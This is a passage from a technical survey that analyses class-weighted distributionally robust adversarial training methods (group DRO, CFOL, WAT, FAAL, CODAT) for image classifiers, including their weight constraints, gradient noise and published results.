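Under the standard regime, both methods fit nearly every training example, including those in the worst group. If the loss is zero on every example, then every group's loss is zero, and so is any weighted sum of the group losses. The network then minimizes both the average and the worst-group objective. The low test accuracy comes from poor generalization within the rare groups, and reweighting zero losses can't correct that.

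Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% in this regime, which contradicts their conclusion that it brings no improvement there. On the other two data sets, the gain was 0.7 points or less. A likely reason for the Waterbirds gain is that many different networks fit the same training data. The weights still affect the early part of training, before the losses vanish, so they can influence which of those networks training produces.

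Regularization (anything that keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly) doesn't help by itself. With the strong penalty, the worst group's test accuracy under ordinary training fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds. The network could no longer fit every training example, and under the average objective the errors fell on the rare groups. Group DRO's large gains come from spreading the errors differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still describes group DRO as a method that needs strong weight decay and early stopping.

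Two further experiments bear on fixed class weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with simply sampling all groups equally often, tuning both:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieves most of the gain on the two image data sets. This simple remedy isn't available on CIFAR-10, because the classes are the same size and standard adversarial training already samples them equally.

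"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" also tests adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. Models generalize worse on small groups, so this gives those groups more weight in training. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. When classes are the same size, it adds the same number to every loss and has no effect. WAT's use of held-out images serves a similar purpose, and it works for classes of equal size because the validation loss includes each class's generalization gap.

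Sagawa and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer adaptive weights. If the loss is convex in the parameters and some technical conditions hold, there is a fixed set of weights under which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimizing any fixed weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its parameters, so even a perfect search over fixed class weights could miss the model with the lowest worst-class loss.

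### Is adversarial training in that regime?

The warning applies to adversarial training if the network classifies nearly all of its attacked training images correctly, with a loss close to zero. This is harder than fitting clean images because the network must correctly classify every point within the perturbation limit, not just the image itself. Sagawa and colleagues mention a related method, by Sinha and colleagues (2018), in which the training loss doesn't vanish.

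The direct evidence would be robust accuracy on the training images, measured for each class, but Pethick and colleagues report robust accuracy only for test and held-out images. They say the average error in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is "almost 1/2", which matches their test accuracy of 51%. Test error can't settle the question, since the CelebA network in the first table had almost no training error despite a test error of 59% on its worst group.

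CFOL raises a class's score only when the network misclassifies an attacked training image of that class. On CIFAR-10, CFOL learned a sampling distribution that favours the hardest classes, so the network must have made more training errors on those classes than on others. However, the scores accumulate over the whole run, so most of these errors could have come from the early epochs.

Pethick and colleagues keep the model from the epoch with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images, and Li and Liu also choose among the models from different epochs. Both teams therefore already use early stopping, one of the two regularizers that made group DRO work. Even if an adversarially trained network would eventually fit its training set, the model they keep may come from well before that point.

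CFOL also raised worst-class robust accuracy on test images, from 23.5% to 32.0% in the main comparison. This is consistent with a network that still makes training errors that the weights can help correct, but the Waterbirds exception shows that a gain doesn't prove this. The warning probably doesn't apply in full to these methods, but nobody can be confident without the training figures. If robust accuracy for cats were about as low on training images as on test images, the network would be underfitting cats, and giving them more weight could help. If it were near 100% on training images, cats would need stronger regularization or more data.

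### Classes as groups

The worst-class objective is group DRO with one group per class and the clean loss replaced by the adversarial loss, $L(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. The loss of group $k$ is then the class robust risk $R_k(\theta)$. If $\ell$ is convex in $\theta$ at every input, then so is $L$, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Results on group DRO for convex losses therefore carry over when the attack is exact, but a deep network's loss is not convex in $\theta$ and PGD is not an exact attack.

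Group DRO normally requires a group label for every training and validation example, according to the 2026 reproducibility study. Using classes as the groups avoids this extra labeling because the examples already have class labels.

The worst-group objective is somewhat less demanding when the groups are the classes themselves, because a network can raise its accuracy on cats just by answering "cat" more often, at the expense of dogs and deer. Part of any gain in worst-class accuracy could come from such a shift, with no improvement in how well the network tells the animals apart. In the Waterbirds dataset, each label appears in two groups, so answering "waterbird" more often helps with waterbirds on both land and water and is a poor way to close the gap between them.

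### Sampling and reweighting differ in their noise

CFOL draws more images from heavily weighted classes, while the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues draws from all groups equally and scales the gradients. With $K$ classes and class probabilities $p$, the two approaches give the same expected gradient if the gradient for class $k$ is scaled by $Kp_k$. Sagawa and colleagues scale by $q_g$ without the factor $K$, which only lowers the effective learning rate. A more important difference is that CFOL mixes its learned weights with uniform ones before using them, and their algorithm doesn't, so the expected gradients match exactly only if both use the same final weights.

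The noise around the expected gradient differs. Let $s_k$ be the average squared length of the gradient for an image of class $k$. The expected squared length of a single update is

$$\sum_k p_k s_k\ \text{ with sampling,}\qquad K\sum_k p_k^2 s_k\ \text{ with reweighting.}$$

The means are the same, so the difference between these two numbers is the difference in variance. If all classes have the same $s_k$, reweighting is at least as noisy as sampling, and equally noisy only when the weights are uniform. The most uneven weights that CFOL allows with ten classes and half uniform sampling are 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the others. With these weights and equal $s_k$, reweighting gives 3.25 times the expected squared length that sampling does. When the noise is much larger than the mean gradient, a reweighted batch of 128 images is then about as noisy as a sampled batch of 39.

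The gap grows if the heavily weighted classes have the largest gradients, which is plausible because they have the highest losses. The order can reverse if the largest gradients come from classes with little weight.

Neither sampling scheme always gives better estimates for setting the class weights. Under the zero-one loss, the expected square of the estimate for class $k$, whose average loss is $L_k$, is $L_k/p_k$ with CFOL's sampling and $KL_k$ with uniform sampling. With CFOL's sampling, this is $1.8L_k$ for the class with probability 0.55 and $20L_k$ for a class with probability 0.05, compared with $10L_k$ for either under uniform sampling. CFOL therefore tracks hard classes more precisely than uniform sampling does, but it tracks easy classes less precisely and may be slower to detect one that has begun to fail. When Pethick and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10, these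 differences had no clear effect on final accuracy.

### Adversarial training is itself a form of DRO

Even without class weights, adversarial training guards against a worst-case distribution. One can show this using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two data distributions are by how far probability has to move to turn the first into the second. Its order-infinity version ($W_\infty$) is the greatest distance that any of the probability has to travel.

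Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution $Q$ within $W_\infty$-distance $\epsilon$ of the data $P$, and forbid moves that change a label. Every such $Q$ comes from shifting each image by at most $\epsilon$. No shift can raise an image's loss above the maximum within that limit, and shifting every image to its own worst point attains all the maxima together. Therefore

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

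The right side is the objective of standard adversarial training. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same correspondence. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) expresses it as a cost of moving an image, which is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it or if the label changes.

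Wasserstein distances of finite order give the attacker more freedom because they limit an average of the perturbation sizes over images. With order 1 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker could leave 90% of the images unchanged and move the rest by 80/255 each.

Changing the class weights and moving the images have different effects. New weights make some images count more but create no new ones, while moves that preserve labels create new images but leave the class proportions as they were. The worst-class objective allows both. Its uncertainty set is

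$$\Big\{\sum_k w_kQ_k\;:\;w\in\Delta,\ \ W_\infty(P_k,Q_k)\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every class } k\Big\}$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of class $k$. For given weights, the worst choice of each $Q_k$ turns the class's loss into $R_k(\theta)$, and the maximum over weights then picks out the worst class. CFOL and WAT therefore solve a single DRO problem in which one worst case sits inside another.

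Work from 2025 and 2026 combines the two in other ways. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) puts a ball of distributions around each group, searches for the worst perturbations by gradient ascent, and minimizes the loss under the worst mixture of the perturbed groups. Its objective is nested like the worst-class objective, but is meant to guard against sampling error and distribution shifts within each group. Each group can also have its own radius, whereas CFOL and WAT use one perturbation limit for all classes.

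In the robust-training experiments of *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), each group is a copy of the data set altered by one attack. The algorithm samples attacks according to their weights, much as CFOL samples classes. A network trained this way should resist the worst of these attacks, but grouping by attack does not protect the weakest class.

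Birrell and Shen analyse an objective that perturbs images and reweights them individually. Their uncertainty set has a single budget for the reweighting and any cost of moving the images. They report that earlier experiments found better robustness with this reweighting. Since each image has its own weight, the method can concentrate on hard images in any class.

Framing these objectives as DRO doesn't remove the mismatch between loss and accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case Wasserstein loss and robust accuracy always rank models the same way only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, and it can rank a model with perfect robust accuracy below one with almost none. The theorem covers the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, so it applies to adversarial training.

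The condition is even stricter for the worst-class objective, where the constant must be the same for all classes. Because the class weights can vary, a separate constant for each label can change which class counts as the worst. Separate constants are harmless when the class proportions are fixed, because they add the same total to every model's loss.

### When reweighting changes nothing

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem that seems to undermine the whole approach. It studies DRO in which the adversary gives each example its own weight. An f-divergence, a measure based on the ratio between new and old probabilities (such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence), limits how far the weights can stray from equal ones. Under the zero-one loss, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error then gives the same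 order as ranking them by their ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%.

Under the 0-1 loss, every misclassified example has a loss of exactly 1, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others, and raising the weight of all errors equally is optimal. For a given divergence and budget, the amount of weight it can shift depends only on the error rate. With the Pearson divergence and a budget of 0.5, one of the settings in the paper's experiments, an ordinary error of 40% becomes a worst-case error of about 75%, and 50% becomes about 85%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error therefore also has the lower worst-case error.

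Two further theorems concern the smooth losses that people use for training:

- With a model that can represent any function and exact knowledge of the data distribution, the DRO solution predicts the same labels as the best ordinary classifier, at least wherever the worst-case distribution has data. This holds for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy.
- With finite data and a model that outputs a single score, any point where the DRO training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle under a steeper loss. This covers deep networks with two classes, but not a ten-class network.

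A steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily, so the second result also implies more sensitivity to outliers.

The zero-one theorem extends to attacked images, because an image's loss under attack is still either 0 or 1. If the adversary can reweight attacked images individually, average robust error determines how models rank. With a hard perturbation limit and the zero-one loss, the objective that Birrell and Shen study would therefore rank models by average robust accuracy. Any benefit from reweighting individual images has to come through the smooth loss used in training.

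When the adversary has to weight whole classes, the error it can reach depends on how errors are spread across the classes, not only on their average. Raising the weight of the cat class also raises the weight of every correctly classified cat. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four equal classes, and another has an error rate of 0.5 on each. Both have an average error of 0.5, so an adversary that weights single images can reach the same error on both. An adversary that weights classes can push the error to 0.8 for the uneven classifier but only 0.5 for the even one.

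Hu and colleagues draw the same distinction and state that their three theorems fail for such structured sets. As a remedy, they propose that the user divide the data into categories whose proportions may change while the data within each category stays the same. Their first suggestion is to use the class labels as the categories.

They tested this on eight data sets with linear models and no attacks, and measured the worst-case error, meaning the error under the worst class proportions within a Kullback–Leibler budget of 0.5. Weighting by class reduced the worst-case error on seven of the eight sets. On a letter-recognition set, it fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a set of satellite images, the worst-case error stayed the same and the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%. Weighting single examples usually did no better than ordinary training.

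### Does the theorem count against plain group DRO?

Zhang and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues as proof that applying DRO directly to robust training is too pessimistic and often does no better than ordinary adversarial training. They add that Sagawa and colleagues found a similar failure in group DRO. They therefore restrict FAAL's class weights to a neighbourhood of the uniform distribution.

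Neither citation supports the step. Hu and colleagues proved their result for weights on single examples and recommended class weights instead. FAAL's uncertainty set is very close to the one they proposed. When classes are equal in size, limiting the change in class proportions is the same as limiting the distance from uniform weights, except for the direction of the divergence.

The failure that Sagawa and colleagues found has a different cause, and a smaller uncertainty set can't fix it. If every class has zero training loss, the weighted loss is zero whether or not the weights are near uniform. The set that Zhang and colleagues present as an alternative to strong regularization doesn't prevent the network from fitting the training data.

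Their own results also count against the claim. They don't test a method labelled group DRO, but they do test WAT, which allows any class weights. On CIFAR-10 with a Preact-ResNet-18, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.7% for TRADES, 30.7% for WAT and 33.6% for FAAL combined with TRADES. WAT thus gained ten points over ordinary TRADES training without restricting the class weights. FAAL's further gain of about three points may not come from its smaller set of allowed weights, because FAAL also uses a different loss to set the weights, updates them for every batch, and averages the network's parameters over time.

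The average accuracies from the same experiment are a better argument for restricting the weights. They were 49.1% for TRADES, 46.2% for WAT and 48.5% for FAAL.

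## What changes when the class weights are kept close to uniform?

FAAL keeps its class weights close to uniform, which may partly explain why it lost less average accuracy than WAT. CFOL and CODAT also restrict the weights, each to a different set.

### Why rule out some of the weights?

When the class weights can range over the full simplex, improving any class but the worst does not lower the objective. If the weights have to stay near uniform, the other classes usually keep some weight, so improving them also lowers the objective.

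Keeping the class weights close to uniform weakens the bound on the worst-class loss. Suppose the set of allowed weights lets any single class have a weight of up to $a$. If no loss is negative, the objective is at least $a$ times the worst-class loss, so the worst-class loss is at most the objective divided by $a$. With the full simplex, $a$ is 1 and the objective equals the worst-class loss. With ten classes and uniform weights only, $a$ is 0.1, and the worst-class loss could be ten times the average.

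A smaller set can also keep the weights steadier, depending on its shape. Over the full simplex, the best weights jump from one class to another whenever a different class becomes the worst. If the smaller set has flat sides and corners, the best weights are usually at a corner and can still jump to another one. If its boundary is curved, they move gradually, except when all the losses are nearly equal.

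### A floor under every weight

CFOL's uniform mixing keeps every class weight at or above $\gamma/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Write $\bar R$ for the average of the class risks. The largest weighted loss under this floor is

$$\max_{w\in\Delta,\;w_k\ge\gamma/K}\;\sum_k w_kR_k\;=\;\gamma\,\bar R+(1-\gamma)\max_k R_k$$

because the best choice is to give every class its minimum and put the rest on the worst. With $\gamma=1/2$, this is the value of 0.65 found earlier for the four-class example, whose losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\gamma=0.8$, which Pethick and colleagues used for a larger network, the value is 0.56.

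This set has corners, so its best weights can change abruptly. CFOL instead avoids this problem by never computing the best weights and by moving its weights only slightly with each small Hedge step.

### A cap on every weight

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Applied to classes, it limits how much weight any one of them can have:

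$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{w\in\Delta}\Big\{\sum_k w_kR_k\;:\;w_k\le\frac{1}{\alpha K}\Big\}$$

One finds the best weights by sorting the classes from highest loss to lowest and giving each the maximum weight until the weights add up to one. In the four-class example, a level of $\alpha=1/2$ caps each weight at 0.5. The weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the value is 0.70, the average loss of the worse half of the classes.

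CVaR also has a dual form, which replaces the search over weights with a search over a single number $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\lambda\Big\{\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_k\max(R_k-\lambda,\,0)\Big\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a threshold, and classes with losses below it contribute nothing. In the example, any $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a value of 0.70. Gradient descent can train $\lambda$ together with the network.

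Pethick and colleagues prove a lemma that links CFOL's floor to a cap. If every class has a weight of at least $\gamma/K$, the other $K-1$ classes hold at least $(K-1)\gamma/K$ between them, so no class can have more than

$$1-\frac{(K-1)\gamma}{K}$$

Setting this equal to CVaR's cap gives $\alpha=1/((1-\gamma)K+\gamma)$. For four classes and $\gamma=1/2$, the cap is 0.625 and $\alpha$ is 0.4.

Although a floor on the class weights also caps them, a cap alone can let some weights fall to zero. At $\alpha=0.4$, CVaR's best weights are 0, 0, 0.375 and 0.625, which give a value of 0.725, compared with 0.65 under the floor. CVaR is therefore a stricter objective than CFOL even with the same maximum weight. Pethick and colleagues suggest that if the floor is there only to make the algorithm work, one might as well minimize CVaR instead.

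They add that this makes sense only for a small number of classes. With 100 classes and $\gamma=1/2$, the matching CVaR objective gives a weight of 0.505 to the worst class, 0.495 to the second worst and nothing to the other 98. CFOL's floor still divides half of the total weight equally among all 100.

Ziyu Xu and colleagues (2020) applied CVaR to class labels as labeled conditional value at risk (LCVaR). They designed it for data sets with unequal class sizes and tested it only with losses computed on the full data set. Pethick and colleagues adapted it to adversarial training in small batches, where its worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 24.4%, close to the 23.5% of standard training. They note that CVaR is known for high variance. Many networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values with statistics from the whole batch, so images with zero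 weight still influence the network.

### FAAL: new weights for every batch

Zhang and colleagues keep FAAL's weights within a fixed distance of uniform. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and call the limit $\tau$. The allowed weights form what people often call a ball around the uniform vector, although the KL divergence is not a true distance. Each training step has three phases:

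1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD, using cross-entropy.
2. Compute the average margin loss of each class on the attacked images, then find the weights in the ball that give the highest weighted margin loss.
3. Multiply each image's cross-entropy by its class's weight and by $K$, average over the batch, and update the network.

When $\tau=0$, every weight is $1/K$, so the factor $K$ makes the method equal to standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the final value of $\tau$ is 0.5.

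Phase 2 doesn't depend on how the other two phases work, so it can also be used with other forms of adversarial training, such as TRADES. Unlike the Hedge weights in WAT and CFOL, FAAL's weights don't depend on their earlier values. A class that has just improved loses its extra weight in the next batch, but a single unrepresentative batch can change the weights a lot.

The weights depend on the margin loss because it reduced the differences between classes more than cross-entropy did when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Preact-ResNet-18. One reason they give is that the margin loss lies between −1 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a class has only 13 images in a batch, a single image whose true label gets a probability of 0.0001 has a cross-entropy of 9.2 and adds 0.71 to the class average. Under the margin loss, no image can add more than 1/13, or about 0.08.

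Zhang and colleagues find the weights with cvxpy, a general-purpose package for convex optimization. This adds little training time. In their timings on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 2.69 minutes with FAAL, 2.63 with TRADES and 2.88 with WAT.

Pethick and colleagues published CFOL a year before FAAL, and they list its DRO formulation and the link to CVaR among their main contributions. Zhang and colleagues don't cite CFOL, and they describe FAAL as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to address robust fairness through DRO. FAAL is new in a narrower way, because it restricts the class weights to a divergence ball and solves for them separately in each batch.

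### The two directions of the KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so "within $\tau$ of uniform" can mean two things. With $u$ for the uniform weights, the two directions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)=\sum_k w_k\log(Kw_k),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,w)=-\frac1K\sum_k\log(Kw_k)$$

Lagrange multipliers give the best weights for each. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss of class $k$, $\lambda$ the multiplier for the divergence limit and $\mu$ the multiplier for the condition that the weights sum to one. For $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)$, setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to zero gives

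$$\ell_k-\lambda\big(\log(Kw_k)+1\big)-\mu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_k\propto e^{\ell_k/\lambda}$$

These weights have the same form as Hedge's, with a step size of $1/\lambda$ and only the current losses in the exponent. For $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,w)$, the same calculation gives

$$\ell_k+\frac{\lambda}{Kw_k}-\mu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_k=\frac{\lambda}{K(\mu-\ell_k)}$$

so each weight is inversely proportional to how far the class's loss lies below $\mu$, which is slightly above the highest loss. In both cases, the only remaining work is to find the multipliers, and a simple numerical search could replace the general-purpose solver.

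In the four-class example, with $\tau=0.5$, the results are:

| Limit | Weights on the four classes | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\Vert\,u)\le0.5$ | 0.025, 0.075, 0.225, 0.675 | 0.71 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,w)\le0.5$ | 0.06, 0.08, 0.15, 0.71 | 0.70 |

The two penalties give close values but different weights. With $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)$, each extra 0.2 of loss triples a class's weight. With $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,w)$, the worst and easiest classes both get more weight than they do with $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)$, and the second worst gets less.

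The difference between the two constraints grows with the radius. Once $\tau$ reaches $\log K$, about 1.39 for four classes and 2.30 for ten, the limit on $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)$ no longer excludes any choice of weights, and FAAL would put all the weight on the worst class. $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,w)$ is infinite if any weight is zero, so limiting it leaves every class some weight at any radius, but with ten classes and $\tau=0.5$ the guaranteed minimum weight is only about 0.03%.

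Zhang and colleagues use $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,w)$ in their generalization theorem. Their pseudo-code passes the class margins and $\tau$ to a function named `solve_kl_dro` but doesn't write out the constraint, so it is unclear from the paper which direction of the KL divergence the experiments used. Anyone reproducing the results should take the direction from the solver in their GitHub code, not from the theorem.

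### How much can one batch reveal about a class?

FAAL uses batches of 128 images, or about 13 per class on CIFAR-10. If the network misclassifies half of a class's attacked images, the error rate measured on 13 of them has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Zhi and colleagues put the robust accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 at 21.2% on cats and 71.9% on ships. The measurement is precise enough to detect a gap that large, but not to rank two classes that are only a few points apart.

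On CIFAR-100, a batch contains 1.28 images per class on average. About 28 of the 100 classes are missing from a typical batch, and another 36 or so have only one image. Zhang and colleagues assign missing classes a margin of −1, the value for a class the network classifies perfectly and with full confidence. Phase 2 therefore moves weight away from the missing classes.

Moving weight away from classes missing from a batch can use up much of the limit. Moving all the weight away from 28 missing classes would require a $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)$ of at least 0.33, but Zhang and colleagues set the limit $\tau$ to 0.05 on CIFAR-100. A large part of the allowed change in weights may then depend on which classes happen to be in the batch, leaving little for differences in difficulty.

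With so few images per class, weighting classes is also close to weighting individual images. Hu and colleagues proved that, under the zero-one loss, weighting individual images does not change how classifiers rank. Their theorem does not apply exactly to FAAL, which uses smooth losses and keeps drawing new batches, but it is a reason to expect less from batch-level class weights on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

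Zhang and colleagues defend unbalanced batches by arguing that the expected gradient of a batch equals the gradient on the full data set. This is true for ordinary training, where the loss is a plain average over images, but not for FAAL, because its weights are a nonlinear function of the batch. The average of the best weights for many batches generally differs from the best weights for the full data set.

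### CODAT: the average plus a penalty for spread

Zhi and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to measure how far the weights are from uniform. For $K$ classes and a radius $\eta$, the limit is

$$\sum_k\frac{(w_k-1/K)^2}{1/K}=K\sum_k\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2\le\eta$$

This divergence is $K$ times the squared Euclidean distance from the uniform weights, so the set is a ball around them, cut off where any weight would become negative.

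As long as no weight reaches zero, the best weights have a simple formula. Write each weight as $w_k=1/K+v_k$, where the changes $v_k$ sum to zero. The weighted loss is then

$$\sum_k w_kR_k=\bar R+\sum_k v_k(R_k-\bar R)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last sum to the length of the vector $v$ times the length of the vector of deviations $R_k-\bar R$. The first length is at most $\sqrt{\eta/K}$. The second is $\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the risks across classes. Their product is $\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, and $v$ attains it by pointing in the same direction as the deviations. This gives the weights and the objective of CODAT:

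$$w_k^*=\frac1K\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,(R_k-\bar R)\right],\qquad \bar R+\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

In the four-class example, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05. A radius of 0.2 gives weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the objective is $0.5+\sqrt{0.2\times0.05}=0.60$.

The algorithm doesn't need to compute the weights. For each batch of 128 images, it attacks the images with PGD, averages the cross-entropy within each class, puts the class averages into the objective and takes a gradient step. On CIFAR-100, CODAT has too few images per class in each batch, as FAAL does, and the pseudo-code doesn't define a value for a class with no images.

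The weights depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between class losses, not on their absolute sizes. If every gap halves, so does the standard deviation, and the weights stay the same. Noise can therefore have a large effect once the classes are about equally hard. Suppose ten classes have the same true risk and their batch averages differ only by normally distributed noise. With $\eta=0.3$, the class with the highest average would typically get a weight of about 0.19, and the one with the lowest about 0.01. These errors would even out over many batches, but they make individual updates noisier.

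### How tight are the limits?

Zhi and colleagues use $\eta=0.3$ for ResNet-18 and $\eta=0.8$ for the larger Wide-ResNet-34-10. These numbers are not comparable with FAAL's $\tau$ or CFOL's $\gamma$. Near the uniform weights, both KL divergences are about half the chi-squared divergence, so $\tau=0.5$ corresponds very roughly to $\eta=1$. The largest weight that one class can get is easier to compare:

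| Method and setting | Largest possible weight for one of ten classes |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 0.10 |
| CODAT, $\eta=0.3$ | 0.26 |
| CODAT, $\eta=0.8$ | 0.37 |
| FAAL, $\tau=0.5$, with $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\Vert\,u)$ | 0.50 |
| CFOL, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.55 |
| FAAL, $\tau=0.5$, with $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,w)$ | 0.57 |
| WAT | 1.00 |

For CODAT, the largest weight is $(1+\sqrt{\eta(K-1)})/K$. At $\eta=0.3$, the worst-class loss could be up to 3.8 times the objective.

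By this measure, CODAT's set of class weights is the smallest apart from that of standard training, although Zhi and colleagues present CODAT as exploring the weight space fully and criticize earlier methods for exploring too little of it. They are right that CODAT needs no extra penalty to keep it from putting all the weight on one class, since such a weighting would have a chi-squared divergence of $K-1$, or 9 for ten classes, far above the radii they use.

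### When the formula gives a negative weight

The derivation of CODAT's formula ignores the condition that weights can't be negative. Zhi and colleagues list this condition at the start of their proof but don't apply it when they solve for the weights. The formula gives class $k$ a negative weight whenever

$$\frac{\bar R-R_k}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}>\frac{1}{\sqrt\eta}$$

that is, when its loss is more than $1/\sqrt\eta$ standard deviations below the average. The threshold is 1.83 standard deviations for $\eta=0.3$ and 1.12 for $\eta=0.8$. Only a radius of at most $1/(K-1)$, or 0.11 for ten classes, rules out negative weights for every possible set of losses.

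In the four-class example, the formula works up to a radius of 0.56. At $\eta=0.8$, it gives weights of −0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55, with a value of 0.700. The best weights without negative values are 0, 0.09, 0.33 and 0.57, with a value of 0.697. The error in the value is tiny, but the negative weight lets the network lower the objective by getting worse on the easiest class. If that class's loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the others don't change, the average loss goes up, but CODAT's objective falls from 0.700 to 0.697.

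If the ten class losses in a batch were normally distributed, at least one weight would be negative in roughly 30% of batches at $\eta=0.3$ and in more than 90% at $\eta=0.8$. Real class losses may behave differently, and Zhi and colleagues don't report how often negative weights occur. They observed that a large radius can make training fail, which they attribute to an overly cautious model, but negative weights may also contribute. An implementation could avoid them by setting any negative weight to zero and solving again for the remaining classes.

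### Does computing the weights separately misalign them?

Zhi and colleagues also fault earlier methods for computing the weights first and then updating the network, with no guarantee that both steps improve the same objective. CODAT puts the weights into a single objective and optimizes them together with the network.

However, separating the steps makes no difference if the weights are the exact best response to the loss that the network trains on. This follows from Danskin's theorem. Let

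$$F(\theta)=\max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_kR_k(\theta)$$

where $W$ is the set of allowed weights. If the risks are smooth in $\theta$ and the best weights $w^*$ are unique, then

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\sum_k w_k^*\,\nabla R_k(\theta)$$

Computing the best weights and then treating them as constants gives the gradient. This works even though the weights change with $\theta$, because a small move away from the maximum has no first-order effect on the objective.

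For CODAT, one can check this directly. The gradient of its objective is

$$\nabla\bar R+\frac{\sqrt\eta}{2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\nabla\mathrm{Var}(R),\qquad\text{where}\quad\nabla\mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac2K\sum_k(R_k-\bar R)\nabla R_k$$

Collecting the terms for each class gives

$$\sum_k\frac1K\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}(R_k-\bar R)\right]\nabla R_k=\sum_k w_k^*\,\nabla R_k$$

An algorithm that computes CODAT's weights, freezes them and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss therefore makes the same update as CODAT. The closed form is convenient, but it gives no better alignment than the two-step method. The identity holds separately for each batch, and the variance of the noisy batch averages tends to exceed the variance of the true class risks, so neither version follows the exact gradient of the objective on the full data set.

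The mismatch is real when the weights and the network depend on different losses, as in FAAL, which sets the weights with the margin loss but trains the network with cross-entropy. The two hypothetical classes in the earlier example had average cross-entropies of 0.80 and 2.31 and average margin losses of 0.10 and 0. FAAL would give more weight to the first class, while the worst mixture for cross-entropy would favour the second. FAAL's update is therefore generally not the gradient of the worst-case cross-entropy or of the worst-case margin loss, and it need not lower either at every step.

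CFOL has the same kind of mismatch, between the zero-one loss and a smooth one. WAT uses a single loss but measures it on different images for the two purposes. Both methods also use Hedge, which doesn't compute a best response to the current losses, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to them. Their justification is instead low regret over the whole run.

A mismatch isn't necessarily harmful. In the fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, using the margin loss for the weights gave better results than using cross-entropy, the aligned choice. The margin loss is closer to what robust accuracy measures, which may matter more than consistency between the two steps. The evidence is limited to one network and one data set.

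Zhi and colleagues don't test their argument about alignment separately. They compare CODAT with WAT and CFOL, among others, but these differ from CODAT in which weights they allow, which losses determine the weights and how quickly the weights adjust. FAAL, the most similar method, is not among their baselines. A direct test would keep CODAT's set of allowed weights and its batch updates, and change only the loss that determines the weights.

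## What do the convergence and generalization guarantees prove?

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, two no-regret players in the worst-class game provably arrive at a model close to the best possible one. Deep networks don't have convex losses, and the theorems published for CFOL, WAT and FAAL are weaker. None gives a useful bound on the worst-class loss of the single network kept at the end of training. With realistic numbers, some of the bounds exceed the highest loss that can occur.

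### From low regret to a good model

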